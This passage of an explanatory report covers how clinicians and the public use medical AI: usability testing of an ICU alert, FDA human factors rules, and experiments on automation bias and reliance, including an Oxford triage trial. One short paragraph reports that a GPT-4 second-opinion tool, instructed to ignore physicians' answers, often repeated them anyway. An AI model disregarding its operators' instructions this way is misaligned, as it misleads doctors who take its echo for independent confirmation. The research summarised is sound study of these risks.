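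The researchers recruited 22 intensive care nurses with an average of 13.8 years of clinical experience and tested them one at a time in a room arranged like a nurses' station. Each nurse had 15 minutes of training, waited 10 minutes and spent about 20 minutes on 18 tasks, three of which were critical. The tasks covered setting up the system, responding to alarms and checking scores, reviewing a patient's data and discharging a patient.

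The researchers counted a task as a success if the nurse completed it without help, even if she had difficulty or had to correct an error. They aimed for a success rate of at least 70%. The nurses succeeded in 90% of all attempts and in 88% of attempts at the critical tasks.

| Task | Critical? | Nurses who succeeded | Cause of errors, according to the researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge an alarm's severity and check the breathing rate | Yes | 73% | Colours differed from the old system |
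| Judge an alarm's severity and check the heart rate | Yes | 91% | Colours differed from the old system |
| Silence an alarm temporarily | Yes | 100% | |
| Check the cardiac arrest score (two tasks) | No | 100% | |
| Set the limits for the cardiac arrest alarm | No | 45% | Button hard to see |
| Find the history of heart rhythm alarms | No | 68% | Information hard to find; unfamiliar device |
| Find the trend of the cardiac arrest score | No | 55% | Information hard to find; unfamiliar device |

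The 22 nurses each attempted 18 tasks, and about 40 of the 396 attempts failed. The three tasks below the 70% goal accounted for 29 of those failures, a concentration the average doesn't show.

The colours are a good example of an error that testing the model alone could never reveal. The nurses' previous system showed alarm severity in red, yellow and cyan, while the new one used red, flashing yellow and steady yellow. If both lists run from most to least severe, a nurse who relied on the old code would mistake a steady yellow alarm, the mildest kind, for a medium one. The border around the AI's score adds to the confusion, because yellow there marks the middle level of risk. The nurses did better on the second severity task than on the first, perhaps because they were learning during the session, but with 22 people the difference could also be chance.

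On the first severity task, 6 of the 22 nurses failed. The researchers count this critical task as having met the goal because 73% of the nurses succeeded, which is above the 70% pass mark. They justify this mark only by saying that it takes account of the device and the clinical environment. Under the FDA's approach, six failures on a critical task would not be a pass. The maker would have to analyse all six and, since it can change the display's colours, would probably have to do so and test again. The pass mark also implies more precision than a sample of 22 allows, since the true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 11% to 50%.

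One advantage of a threshold is that a maker who sets it beforehand cannot explain away a bad result. But each task should have its own threshold, based on the harm that failure could cause, and 70% is very low for any critical task.

Two other choices probably made the results look better than they would on a ward. The 10-minute wait was far shorter than the hour that the FDA accepts in some cases. Oh and colleagues also did not classify setting the cardiac arrest alarm limits as critical, although a wrong limit could leave staff without a warning. More than half of the nurses failed this task. The researchers expect training and continued use to reduce the errors caused by differences between the old and new systems. That may be true, but the FDA would want data showing it.

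The nurses' opinions were a poor guide to these failures. Their average satisfaction rating was 4.5 out of 5. They rated "Changing the alarm limits" as one of the two most useful functions, at 4.7, even though 12 of the 22 could not set the limits for the cardiac arrest alarm. Tasks on changing the heart rate alarm limits went well. On a standard ten-question usability scale, the system scored 67.3 out of 100, which counts as "OK".

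The test also didn't examine what nurses do when the score is wrong, which is the most important question for an AI system. All 22 nurses could read the score, but no task required them to use it to make a decision. A nurse could pass all 18 tasks and still leave a patient in visible distress because the screen showed a 20. The researchers could have tested for this by adding a few patients whose scores contradicted their condition, as experimenters do when they plant wrong advice. The tasks also didn't test whether nurses noticed the age of a score, which the display shows in minutes.

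### What a mock ward leaves out

Even a well-designed simulation is short, and the participants know that someone is watching. Alert fatigue builds up over weeks of false alarms. Testers can include false alarms in the session, but showing a nurse six in an hour only slightly imitates the effect of seeing hundreds over several months. Automation bias may grow similarly, as staff see the system being right day after day. Simulated tests are therefore better at finding confusing buttons, colours and wording than at predicting how much attention people will pay to an alert after six months.

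The FDA recommends testing in actual use where simulation is inadequate, after simulated tests have made the device reasonably safe. It gives the example of a home dialysis machine, because results from a conference room may not apply in a home. A manufacturer can also collect actual-use data during a clinical study, but participants usually get different training and closer supervision than ordinary users, so they may make fewer errors.

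### When a maker has to submit a test

Unlike FDA guidance, the agency's quality regulation is binding. It requires makers of certain devices to validate their designs, and no type of device is automatically exempt from human factors work, as Fiala and Maiorana explain. The May 2026 guidance covers only what makers submit to the agency.

The FDA took ten years to settle this. In 2016 it drafted a list of device types for which it wanted human factors data, and in December 2022 it replaced the list with a draft based on risk, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2026). Under the 2022 draft, any new device with a critical task would have needed a validation test in its submission. The final version, in force since August 1, 2026, adds a further question that lets some of these devices off, as Lenz (2026), in *FDA Issues Final Guidance for Content of Human Factors Information*, describes.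 There are now three submission categories:

| Category | When it applies | What the maker sends | One of the FDA's examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The maker modifies a device without changing its interface, users, uses, setting, training or labelling | A conclusion and a short summary | A new detection algorithm in gut lesion software |
| 2 | No critical task is new or affected, or the maker can justify leaving out test data | Also a description of the users and the interface, known use problems, and the reasons for sending no test | A simple blood lancet much like those already on the market |
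| 3 | A critical task is new or affected, and test data are needed | A full report with the use-related risk analysis and a validation test | An implanted pump whose programming screen changes from monochrome to a colour touchscreen |

The added question concerns devices with critical tasks. To answer it, the maker considers how safely people have used similar interfaces for the same purpose, how complex the interface is, and whether the existing risk controls are adequate. Fiala and Maiorana say a test is likely to be needed for complex interfaces, such as those for monitoring or changing settings, and for device types with known use errors. Maiorana declined to define complexity exactly and named AI as one of the features that keep changing what it means.

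The invented ward alert would probably fall into category 3, because it is new, has several critical tasks and is used for monitoring. Lenz asks whether a history of safe use could excuse a complex interface from testing, which is still an open question. Nurses' long record of safely using similar-looking alerts would be a weak reason to skip testing the ward alert if those older alerts only reported, say, that the heart rate had passed 120. A nurse can check a heart rate against the monitor in seconds but can't check a 70% chance of deterioration that way, even if both messages appear in the same box on the screen.

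Lenz also doubts that the new question will save makers much work. In her experience, FDA reviewers expect results from human factors studies and may ask for them even when a maker thinks they aren't required. Every applicant must now give a category on the electronic submission form, which draws attention to human factors in every review and could lead to more tests. Inspectors may also look more closely at the records makers keep themselves.

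The FDA's main document on AI-enabled devices is a January 2025 draft. It had been on the agency's second-priority list for fiscal 2026, together with the human factors guidance that the agency did finish. In the draft, the FDA covers performance validation and usability evaluation separately. This matters because a nurse may operate the software perfectly and still make worse decisions with it. The draft builds on earlier principles of good machine learning practice, in which the FDA emphasized how the human and the AI perform as a team rather than how the model performs in isolation. To measure team performance, a maker usually has clinicians judge the same cases with and without the AI. A summative usability study can't replace that comparison.

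Regulation of generative AI, which produces text or images, is at an earlier stage. In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that contain it. According to *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026), the discussion paper is neither draft nor final guidance. It contains 26 questions for the public, including some on AI agents and on assessing a device's competencies before it reaches the market. Testing such a device is harder because its wording can change from one use to the next. Fifteen nurses may each see a different summary of the same patient, and one nurse's error may come from a sentence that appeared only in that nurse's summary.

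### Decision support outside device review

Much clinical decision support software never goes through this process. Since 2016, US law has excluded some of it from the definition of a medical device. To qualify for the exclusion, the software must be for health professionals, not patients, and must not analyse medical images or certain signals and patterns. It must also let the professional independently review the basis of each recommendation, so that she does not have to rely mainly on the software. Jones Day's *A Relaxing 2026?* (2026) reports that the FDA issued updated final guidance on decision support in January 2026.

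A program that recommends an antibiotic and shows the guideline and laboratory results behind its advice could fall outside device review. A ward alert that displays only "0.7" would be less likely to, because a nurse cannot see how the software arrived at the number.

The exclusion from FDA device review depends on what the software is intended for and what it lets the professional review, not on how often anyone carries out the review. A doctor with 30 patients and a minute for each may accept the recommended antibiotic without opening the guideline. In a simulated-use test, testers could give doctors several recommendations, one of them based on an outdated laboratory result that is visible on the screen, and count how many doctors notice. The maker of excluded software does not have to send the FDA any such test, so a hospital that wants the results has to ask the maker for them or run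 the test itself.

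## Experiments with professionals on set cases

Experiments on set cases test whether an AI's output improves professionals' decisions, which the Korean usability test did not examine. Researchers give professionals a fixed set of cases with known answers and compare their decisions with and without the AI. The cases are usually scans or vignettes (short written descriptions of patients). No patient's treatment depends on the answers, so researchers can deliberately include wrong advice and count how many professionals follow it.

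Most of this work is about diagnosis. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, by Strong, Rogers and colleagues, reviewed 140 studies published between 2015 and October 2025 and found fewer on triage, treatment decisions or administrative work than on diagnosis. The studies also defined effectiveness inconsistently, which makes their results hard to compare.

### Setting up the comparison

In the simplest design, a doctor answers a case alone, then sees the AI's answer and may change her own. Researchers can see which answers changed, and they need few participants because each doctor serves as her own comparison. However, a second look at a case can help even without AI. In *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, for example, 42 physicians worked through the same 40 cases twice in one day, so some of any improvement could come from reconsidering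 the cases.

A crossover experiment avoids this problem. Every doctor works both with and without the AI. Half start with it and half without, and the two rounds are often several weeks apart so that the doctors forget the cases. This design assumes that using the AI does not change how a doctor later works without it.

Researchers who doubt that assumption can randomly assign doctors to parallel groups, one with AI and one without. *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* compared 53 participants who had AI with 44 who did not, across 556 case evaluations. Parallel groups need more people because doctors differ in skill, and a small trial may put more of the better ones in one group.

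### Taking good advice and refusing bad advice

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, used the simplest design, with 46 physicians in dermatology from 21 countries. In their system, CORA, a large language model searches guidelines and a textbook, answers a question and shows the passages it used. Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions. They first answered each question alone, then saw CORA's answer and judged whether each cited passage supported it, and finally kept or changed their original answer.

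Over the 736 decisions, accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Thirty-seven physicians improved, eight stayed the same and one got worse. But an average can rise while some doctors give up correct answers, so Chanda and colleagues also calculated two measures of reliance:

- Relative AI reliance covers decisions where the physician was wrong at first and CORA was right. It is the share in which the physician adopted CORA's answer.
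- Relative self-reliance covers decisions where the physician was right at first and CORA was wrong. It is the share in which the physician kept the correct answer.

AI reliance and self-reliance should ideally both be 100%. A doctor who copies everything the AI suggests would score 100% on AI reliance and 0% on self-reliance, and a doctor who ignores it would score the reverse. The table shows the calculation. Two of its rows, one where the physician and CORA were both right and one where both were wrong, were worked out by subtraction from the published totals.

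| Physician's first answer | CORA's answer | Decisions | Right in the end | Reliance measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 171 | 110 | Adopted correct advice: 110/171 = 64.3% |
| Right | Wrong | 48 | 31 | Resisted wrong advice: 31/48 = 64.6% |
| Right | Right | 473 | 467 | |
| Wrong | Wrong | 44 | 0 | |
| All | | 736 | 608 | |

The physicians did not copy CORA blindly, but they made both kinds of mistake at about the same rate. In 61 decisions they rejected advice that would have corrected them, and in 17 they changed a correct answer to a wrong one that CORA recommended. (In another six they switched to a wrong answer even though CORA had agreed with their correct one, perhaps by a slip.) If they had always chosen the better of their own answer and CORA's, they would have been right 94% of the time.

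### Citations as a reason to believe

Resistance to wrong advice depended heavily on whether the physician thought the citations backed it up:

| | At least one citation judged supportive | No citation judged supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted correct advice | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Resisted wrong advice | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Trusting the citations was reasonable, since CORA was right 93% of the time on questions where most of the physicians judged at least one citation supportive, compared with 66% on the others. But that trust caused problems when CORA was wrong and its citations looked convincing. Chanda and colleagues suggest that a passage can be about the right disease or drug without containing the evidence needed to answer the question.

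The figures for wrong advice come from only 48 decisions, and the 95% confidence interval for the 35% runs from 17% to 53%. The experiment does not establish that the citations caused the deference, because the physicians rated them after seeing CORA's answer. A physician who found a wrong answer persuasive might have judged its citations supportive for that reason. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to randomly assign supportive citations, merely relevant ones or none to right and wrong answers, much as Chanda and colleagues propose. Their experiment also had no version of CORA without citations, so the 12-point gain could come from the answers, the passages, the second look or a mixture.

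### What happens when researchers plant the errors

CORA's errors were not planted. Researchers can also plant errors deliberately, which gives them more errors to study and lets them choose which doctors see one. In 2023 Jabbour and colleagues gave 457 US hospital clinicians vignettes of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays. Without AI, the clinicians' diagnoses were 73% accurate. Advice from a standard model raised accuracy by about 3 percentage points, while advice from a deliberately biased model, such as one that tended to diagnose pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over, lowered it by about 11 points.

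Some clinicians also saw a picture of which parts of the X-ray had influenced the model. With the biased model, the picture often highlighted irrelevant areas. This might have warned the clinicians, but their accuracy still fell by about 9 points, compared with 11 without the picture, and that difference could be chance. Chanda and colleagues' results raise the possibility that material meant to help doctors check an answer can make a wrong one more believable.

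*Augmentation or erosion?* reviews an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that found much larger effects. Twenty-seven radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
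|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The comparison between right and wrong suggestions has no baseline without suggestions, so it combines the harm from bad advice with the help from good advice. Still, experienced radiologists who got more than half the ratings wrong had probably been influenced by the suggestions. Experience reduced the effect but did not remove it. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* also found that more training gave marked protection, but it tested only 20 residents and used written descriptions instead of images.

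In a study first circulated in 2023, Agarwal and colleagues had 180 radiologists assess chest X-rays with and without AI predictions. The AI alone was more accurate than most of the radiologists, but seeing its predictions did not improve the radiologists' accuracy on average. They gave the predictions too little weight relative to their own judgement, and treated the two as independent evidence although both came largely from the same image.

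Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini, in *Calibrating Reliance* (2026), found similar underuse in other specialties. They pooled six studies with more than 300 medical professionals, who read knee scans, spinal X-rays, heart tracings and endoscopy videos. Participants gave an initial diagnosis, saw advice from an AI that was typically about 80% accurate, then gave a final answer. Their accuracy rose by about 3.5 percentage points. When the advice contradicted them, they kept their own diagnosis 72% of the time. They usually resisted wrong advice, but also tended to keep their own wrong answers when the AI was right.

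The timing of the advice may explain part of the difference from the mammogram experiment. A radiologist who sees a suggestion before making up her mind can drift towards it, while one who has already written down a diagnosis has a reason to stand by it. Dratsch and colleagues also gave their readers ten correct suggestions in a row before the first wrong one. Automation bias therefore varies with how the AI presents its advice and what the user has seen it do before, so a single figure for "how often doctors follow wrong advice" would be little use.

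Results also depend on how reliance is measured. Cabitza and colleagues report "appropriate reliance" of 28%, but when doctor and AI are both right, their formula counts the case as appropriate only if the doctor becomes more confident. A doctor who was already completely confident cannot, so the case lowers the score. Chanda and colleagues' two measures avoid this by leaving out cases in which doctor and AI agree.

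### Better than the doctor, or better than the AI?

In the table of CORA's results, CORA alone was right in 644 of the 736 decisions (87.5%). So physicians with CORA did about 12 percentage points better than physicians alone and about 5 points worse than CORA alone.

The comparison with the person alone matters to a clinic deciding whether to give its doctors the tool. If the law or the hospital requires a doctor to make the decision, an improvement over that doctor's unaided work is worth having. The comparison with the AI alone is more useful to designers, since it shows whether the doctor and AI together are less accurate than the AI alone. Even if they are, that wouldn't necessarily mean the clinic should remove the doctor, because CORA answered questions in which somebody had already collected the facts and listed the possible answers. On a real ward, a doctor or nurse usually does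 that work.

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) analyzed 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023, in medicine and other fields. People with AI did better than people alone (Hedges' *g* = 0.64) but slightly worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI (*g* = −0.23). Hedges' *g* is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the typical spread of scores within a group.

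Results varied widely around these averages, and much depended on who was better to begin with. When people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46), but when the AI outperformed people, the combination fell short of the AI (*g* = −0.54). One team of researchers used the same experimental set-up for several tasks, with an AI that was 73% accurate on both of these:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
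|---|---|---|---|
| Identify birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spot fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues think that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. Someone who knows birds can tell when the AI has confused two species, but someone who can barely tell a fake review from a real one has little basis for overruling the AI. If they are right, better models will make it harder for a doctor using AI to outperform the AI alone, even as the doctor benefits more from using it. CORA's physicians fit this pattern.

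Showing explanations or the AI's confidence made no significant difference on average. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest dividing the work instead, so that the AI does only the parts it does better than people. Only 3 of the 106 experiments tested this, too few to say whether it works. Their data end in June 2023, before most of the experiments with doctors and large language models.

Later reviews of those experiments suggest that doctors diagnose modestly better with LLM assistance than alone. In *The Effect of LLM Assistance on Diagnostic Accuracy*, Feuerriegel reports a meta-analysis of 15 studies with 498 physicians that found an effect size of *g* = 0.20 (95% confidence interval 0.12 to 0.29). If scores follow a bell curve, this would move a doctor from the 50th percentile to about the 58th.

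Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, are more cautious. They found only ten eligible peer-reviewed studies up to June 2025, and these measured such different outcomes that each pooled result rests on two or three studies. Combined scores on diagnosis and treatment rose by 4.9 percentage points, with a confidence interval from 0.7 to 9.1. But the prediction interval, the range in which the effect in a new setting would probably fall, ran from a loss of 32 points to a gain of 41. The two studies pooled for diagnostic accuracy could not settle whether AI helped, because their data were compatible with anything from a collapse to a thirtyfold increase. Working with the AI saved no time overall. It improved the quality of clinical documents, but factual error rates remained at roughly 26% to 36%. In studies that also tested the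 AI alone, doctors working with it did not always outperform it.

### Who answers first

The best-known trial with a disappointing result is a 2024 study by Goh and colleagues. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, 50 physicians had an hour to work through up to six vignettes, either with GPT-4 (a language model from OpenAI) and the usual references or with the references alone. The median scores were 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Although GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it, the physicians who had access to it benefited little.

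In 2025, Goh and colleagues published a second trial, with 92 physicians, on managing patients. Physicians with GPT-4 scored about 6.5 percentage points higher than those without it and took about two minutes longer per case. Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026) note in *AI Consilium* that physicians with GPT-4 did not necessarily do better than GPT-4 alone.

Some of the same researchers suspected that the way physicians used the model was to blame. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), Everett, Bunning and colleagues reused the 2024 vignettes with a version of GPT-4 instructed to work through each case with the doctor. It gave its own analysis, listed where it and the doctor agreed or disagreed, and criticised each diagnosis. The study randomly assigned 70 physicians either to see the AI's opinion before forming their own or to answer first.

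| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians with the usual references only | 75% |
| AI as second opinion | 82% |
| AI as first opinion | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

Physicians scored higher with both ways of using the AI than with the usual references. Since the physicians' unaided scores and the AI's own scores were close to those in 2024, Everett and colleagues credit the structured workflow for the improvement. That is plausible, but the two trials recruited different people a year apart. About a third of the physicians in the earlier trial had never used generative AI before, compared with 8% in the later one. The 75% also came from the second-opinion group's answers before they saw the AI, and no group took a second look without it.

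The 3-point difference between first and second opinion could be due to chance, because the trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about 10 points. But the first-opinion group did better on the final diagnosis and next steps by a statistically significant 9 points. In a separate analysis of 52 clinical studies, Liu and colleagues found that clinicians gained more from seeing the AI's output together with the case than from judging the case first, according to the abstract Fitton (2025) circulated in *Human-AI teaming in healthcare*. Junior clinicians also gained more than senior ones.

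These averages don't show which order is safer. If seeing the AI's opinion first makes doctors more likely to accept whatever it suggests, they will score higher on any set of cases where the AI is mostly right, but they may also follow it more often when it is wrong. A hospital choosing between the two orders would want both reliance measures for each. In the second-opinion group, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 36% of cases after the doctor saw the AI's opinion and fell in 8%.

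Physicians' answers also influenced the AI when it gave a second opinion. Everett and colleagues compared 29 cases from each group. The AI's analysis included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of cases when the physician answered first, compared with 3% when the AI went first. The model had instructions to ignore the physician's answers but did not always do so. A second opinion that repeats the first makes the physician more confident but adds little information. To avoid this, the software could produce the AI's analysis before it receives the physician's answer, and hide the analysis until the physician has committed to an answer.

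### How reliance changes with use

Each physician in the experiments by Chanda and Everett worked with the AI for about an hour at most. A doctor who uses it for six months will see where it tends to be wrong, or will perhaps stop checking because it is nearly always right. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, found that only 51 of 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance had dealt with such changes. They define four effects that researchers should estimate separately. In an invented example, these are the shares of cases that four groups of similar doctors get right on the same day, six months into a trial:

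| Experience with the AI before today | Has the AI today? | Cases right |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 70% |
| None | Yes | 80% |
| Six months | Yes | 74% |
| Six months | No | 66% |

The immediate effect is the change when somebody who has never used the AI starts using it, 80 − 70 = 10 percentage points. The habituation effect is the change as users gain experience with it, 74 − 80 = −6. The global effect is the sum of the two, 74 − 70 = 4, which is the change a hospital would get by giving the AI to everyone and leaving it in place. The skilling effect, 66 − 70 = −4, compares doctors who lose the AI after getting used to it with doctors who have never used it, and is relevant to the worry that long use erodes skill.

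A one-session experiment would measure the 10-point gain and miss that it later shrinks to 4. It could also underestimate the system's benefit if habituation is positive, as it would be if doctors were clumsy or suspicious on the first day and gradually learned which advice to trust.

Running the experiment for longer does not solve the problem if each case is randomly assigned to be handled with or without the AI's advice. By month six, the doctors handling the cases without AI have grown used to having it. If that partial exposure changed them as much as constant use would, the results in this example would be 74% with AI and 66% without, a gain of 8 points, which is twice the true figure.

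Wang and Baiocchi propose a "stepped double wedge" design instead. Some doctors have the AI throughout, some never have it, some start using it at different times, and some have it from the beginning and lose it at different times. On the day a doctor first gets the AI, researchers can compare her with doctors who have never had it to measure the immediate effect, and with doctors who have always had it to measure habituation. They can measure the skilling effect by comparing doctors who have just lost the AI with those who never had it.

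This precision requires more participants, because dividing doctors among so many schedules leaves fewer in each. Researchers who want only the global effect can do better with two plain groups. The method also assumes that the algorithm stays the same throughout and that one doctor's use doesn't influence another's decisions. But vendors update their software, and nurses on a ward tell each other which alerts to ignore. Wang and Baiocchi tested the design with mathematics and simulated data, so nobody yet knows how well it would work in a hospital.

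### Applying the results to real patients

Experiments that plant wrong advice usually include far more of it than hospitals would accept in practice. In the mammogram study, 30% of the later suggestions were wrong. Consider 1,000 cases that doctors would get right on their own, and assume they give up their answer for 35% of wrong suggestions, roughly as with CORA. They would lose about 105 correct answers if the advice were wrong in 300 cases, and about 11 if it were wrong in 30. A hospital should therefore not expect the average accuracy found in an experiment. As a first estimate, it can apply the experiment's two reliance rates to its own numbers.

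Even that estimate assumes that the rates stay the same when errors become rare. They may change, because a doctor who has seen 200 correct suggestions in a row has less reason to examine the next one. If so, an experiment with many planted errors would understate how readily doctors accept bad advice, in addition to exaggerating how often they encounter it.

The pace also differs from ordinary practice. Everett and colleagues told participants to put quality before quantity, and cases took about 11 minutes on average. Chanda and colleagues' software made physicians judge every cited passage before continuing, but a doctor with a full waiting room might not judge any. Participants in these experiments also didn't have to answer for mistakes. Real responsibility could make doctors check more carefully, or make them reluctant to overrule software if they might have to justify doing so later.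 The experiments can't show which would happen.

Volunteers may also be unusually favourable towards AI. Before Everett and colleagues' trial began, 91% of participants were open to using AI for complex clinical reasoning. Cardiologists in *A large language model for complex cardiology care* knew whether they had the AI's help, which may have influenced their opinions of its usefulness.

Some researchers have made the cases more realistic. The cardiology study used real patients' records and let the cardiologists see the original scans as well as the text reports given to the model. General cardiologists noted an important omission from those reports in fewer than 8% of cases. The cardiologists still did not take a history or examine the patient. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* had physicians hold spoken consultations with simulated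 patients while the AI made suggestions, so they had to gather the facts themselves. A written vignette supplies those facts, so a study that uses one can't test whether an early suggestion from the AI stops a doctor from asking the question that would have proved it wrong.

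## Experiments with the public, and whether benchmarks or simulated users can replace them

When someone at home asks a chatbot about a headache, the patient is the operator and no professional checks the decision. More than 40 million people a day use ChatGPT for health information, according to an OpenAI report described in Axios' *40 million people turn to ChatGPT for health care* (2026). Doctors know which symptoms matter and can often recognise a bad suggestion, but most patients can't, so experiments with physicians are a poor guide to what patients will do. Recruiting members of the public takes time and money, so developers often test a medical chatbot with exam questions or have a second language model play the patient. A trial led from Oxford compared both substitutes with real people on the same medical problems.

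### The Oxford trial

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (February 2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues recruited 1,298 UK adults. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios and agreed on the best action in each: self-care, a routine GP appointment, urgent primary care, the emergency department or an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could plausibly explain each scenario. In one, a 20-year-old student suddenly gets a very severe headache at the cinema, and the list includes meningitis and bleeding around the brain.

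The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three chatbots (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, which also searches the web) or to a control group. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet search or their own knowledge. Each participant handled up to two scenarios, giving 600 responses per group. For each scenario, participants chose an action and named the conditions they had considered. The conditions counted as correct if at least one was on the doctors' list. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models to measure how well they performed alone.

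| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model names one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant names one in the final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone chooses the right action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant chooses the right action | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

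The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the people using chatbots. If a third of the chatbot users' answers included a relevant condition, about 47% of the control group's answers would have.

The four groups did about equally well at choosing the right action. They were right in 43% of responses, against 20% expected from guessing, and every group tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was. This result matters more for safety than whether participants could name the illness, because a patient can call an ambulance in time without knowing its name. The models also did worse on this measure. On their own they chose the right action only 56% of the time, so a participant who followed their advice exactly would still have been wrong in more than four cases out of ten.

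### Where the right answers were lost

The models named a relevant condition about 95% of the time when given the full scenario and about 69% of the time in conversation with participants. Participants included one in their final answer at most 34% of the time. Working from a conversation instead of the full text therefore lowered the rate by about 26 percentage points, and it fell by at least another 34 points between the models' replies and the participants' final answers.

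To find out why, Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations. In 16, the participant's opening message left out information needed to identify the condition. Seven of those 16 mentioned more symptoms later, either prompted by the model or on their own. Some asked narrow questions such as "Could this be related to stress?", which limited the model's likely responses. One seems to have withheld information to check the chatbot's suggestions against it later.

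The models also made mistakes. Two participants described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words, but one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. In another conversation, the model gave part of a US phone number and advised calling Australia's emergency line, although the participants lived in the UK.

Even when a model mentioned a relevant condition, it usually mentioned others too. The chatbots suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, of which 34% were correct. Participants listed 1.33, of which 39% were correct, so they did only slightly better than if they had picked at random from the chatbot's suggestions.

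The scoring may explain part of the gap between models and people. An answer needed only one relevant condition to count as correct, so a model that listed many possibilities had an advantage over a person who wrote down one. That could not explain why the control group did better than the chatbot users, unless the control group also wrote longer lists. The trial does not establish why the control group did better. People using a search engine may have compared several pages, or the chatbot may have distracted people from a sensible first guess. The scenarios mostly involved common conditions, which many people already know something about.

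The participants were also acting as patients. They had a written description of the symptoms, whereas a real patient has to notice the symptoms and find words for them. But a real patient can answer follow-up questions that the scenario doesn't cover, and has a stronger reason than a £2.25 fee to get the answer right. Fear and pain could make real patients more or less careful, so the trial's percentages can't be applied directly to people who are ill.

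### Exam questions and simulated patients

Bean and colleagues also tested the models on 236 questions about the conditions in their scenarios, taken from MedQA, a widely used set of medical licensing questions. The models mostly reached the usual pass mark of about 60%. For each combination of model and scenario, they then compared the exam score with the results of the people who had used that model. The exam score was higher in all 30 comparisons for naming conditions and in 26 of 30 for choosing an action.

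Scores on the exam questions overstated how well people would do with the models' help. They also did not show which scenarios would cause trouble, because they were largely unrelated to people's results. In several cases a model scored over 80% on the questions while fewer than 20% of the people using it gave the right answer. An exam question already contains the important facts and a short list of answers, so it leaves out both steps at which the trial's participants lost information.

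To simulate patients, the researchers had a language model play the patient in one of the scenarios and consult one of the three chatbots. They ran each combination of scenario and chatbot ten times, for 300 conversations in all. The simulated patients named a relevant condition in 61% of cases, well below the 95% the models achieved on their own, so the simulation reproduced some of the loss that occurs in conversation. They chose the right action in 57% of cases, almost the same as the models' own 56%, as would happen if they mostly accepted the chatbot's advice.

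The simulation also predicted poorly which scenarios people would find difficult. When simulated patients scored 10 percentage points higher on a scenario, people scored only 2 to 3 points higher at choosing an action. For naming conditions, the scores showed no relationship, although with ten scenarios per model the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a moderate one. The simulated patients also behaved too much alike. In 26 of the 30 combinations, all ten simulated patients chose the right action or all ten chose a wrong one, while real participants with the same scenario disagreed with each other.

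Studies outside medicine suggest why. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared how 451 people and 31 simulated users, each based on a different language model, worked through 165 tasks with AI agents. The simulated users were too cooperative, wrote in too uniform a style and showed little of the frustration or vagueness of real people, so the agents succeeded more often with them than with real people. The simulated users also gave more positive feedback.

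*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria on retail customer service tasks. The simulations overestimated the agent's performance on moderately difficult tasks and underestimated it on hard ones, so testers could not correct the results by subtracting a fixed amount. The simulations were least accurate as stand-ins for speakers of Indian English and African American English, so a developer who relied on them could miss problems that mainly affect those groups.

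Simulated patients are still useful early in development, when a team wants to find obvious faults overnight and fix them before recruiting participants. Researchers keep building such tests, including *SIM-UT* (2026), a framework for evaluating chatbots that decide how urgently a patient needs care (medical triage). But a good score with simulated patients is weak evidence that a chatbot will be safe for real ones.

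### What carries over to newer models

The trial's data are from August to October 2024, and its three models are now old, so its percentages don't measure how well a chatbot performs in late 2026. Newer models have more medical knowledge, and a model that asked better questions could prevent some of the errors caused by participants' incomplete messages. A model that gave a single clear recommendation could also reduce errors at the end, when participants had to choose among several suggestions. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but think it is unclear whether their users would also do better.

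Patients often don't know which symptoms matter, and better models will not change that. Doctors deal with this by asking questions. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a classic outpatient study in which doctors made a diagnosis after reading the referral letter and questioning the patient. That diagnosis matched the one finally accepted in 66 of 80 cases.

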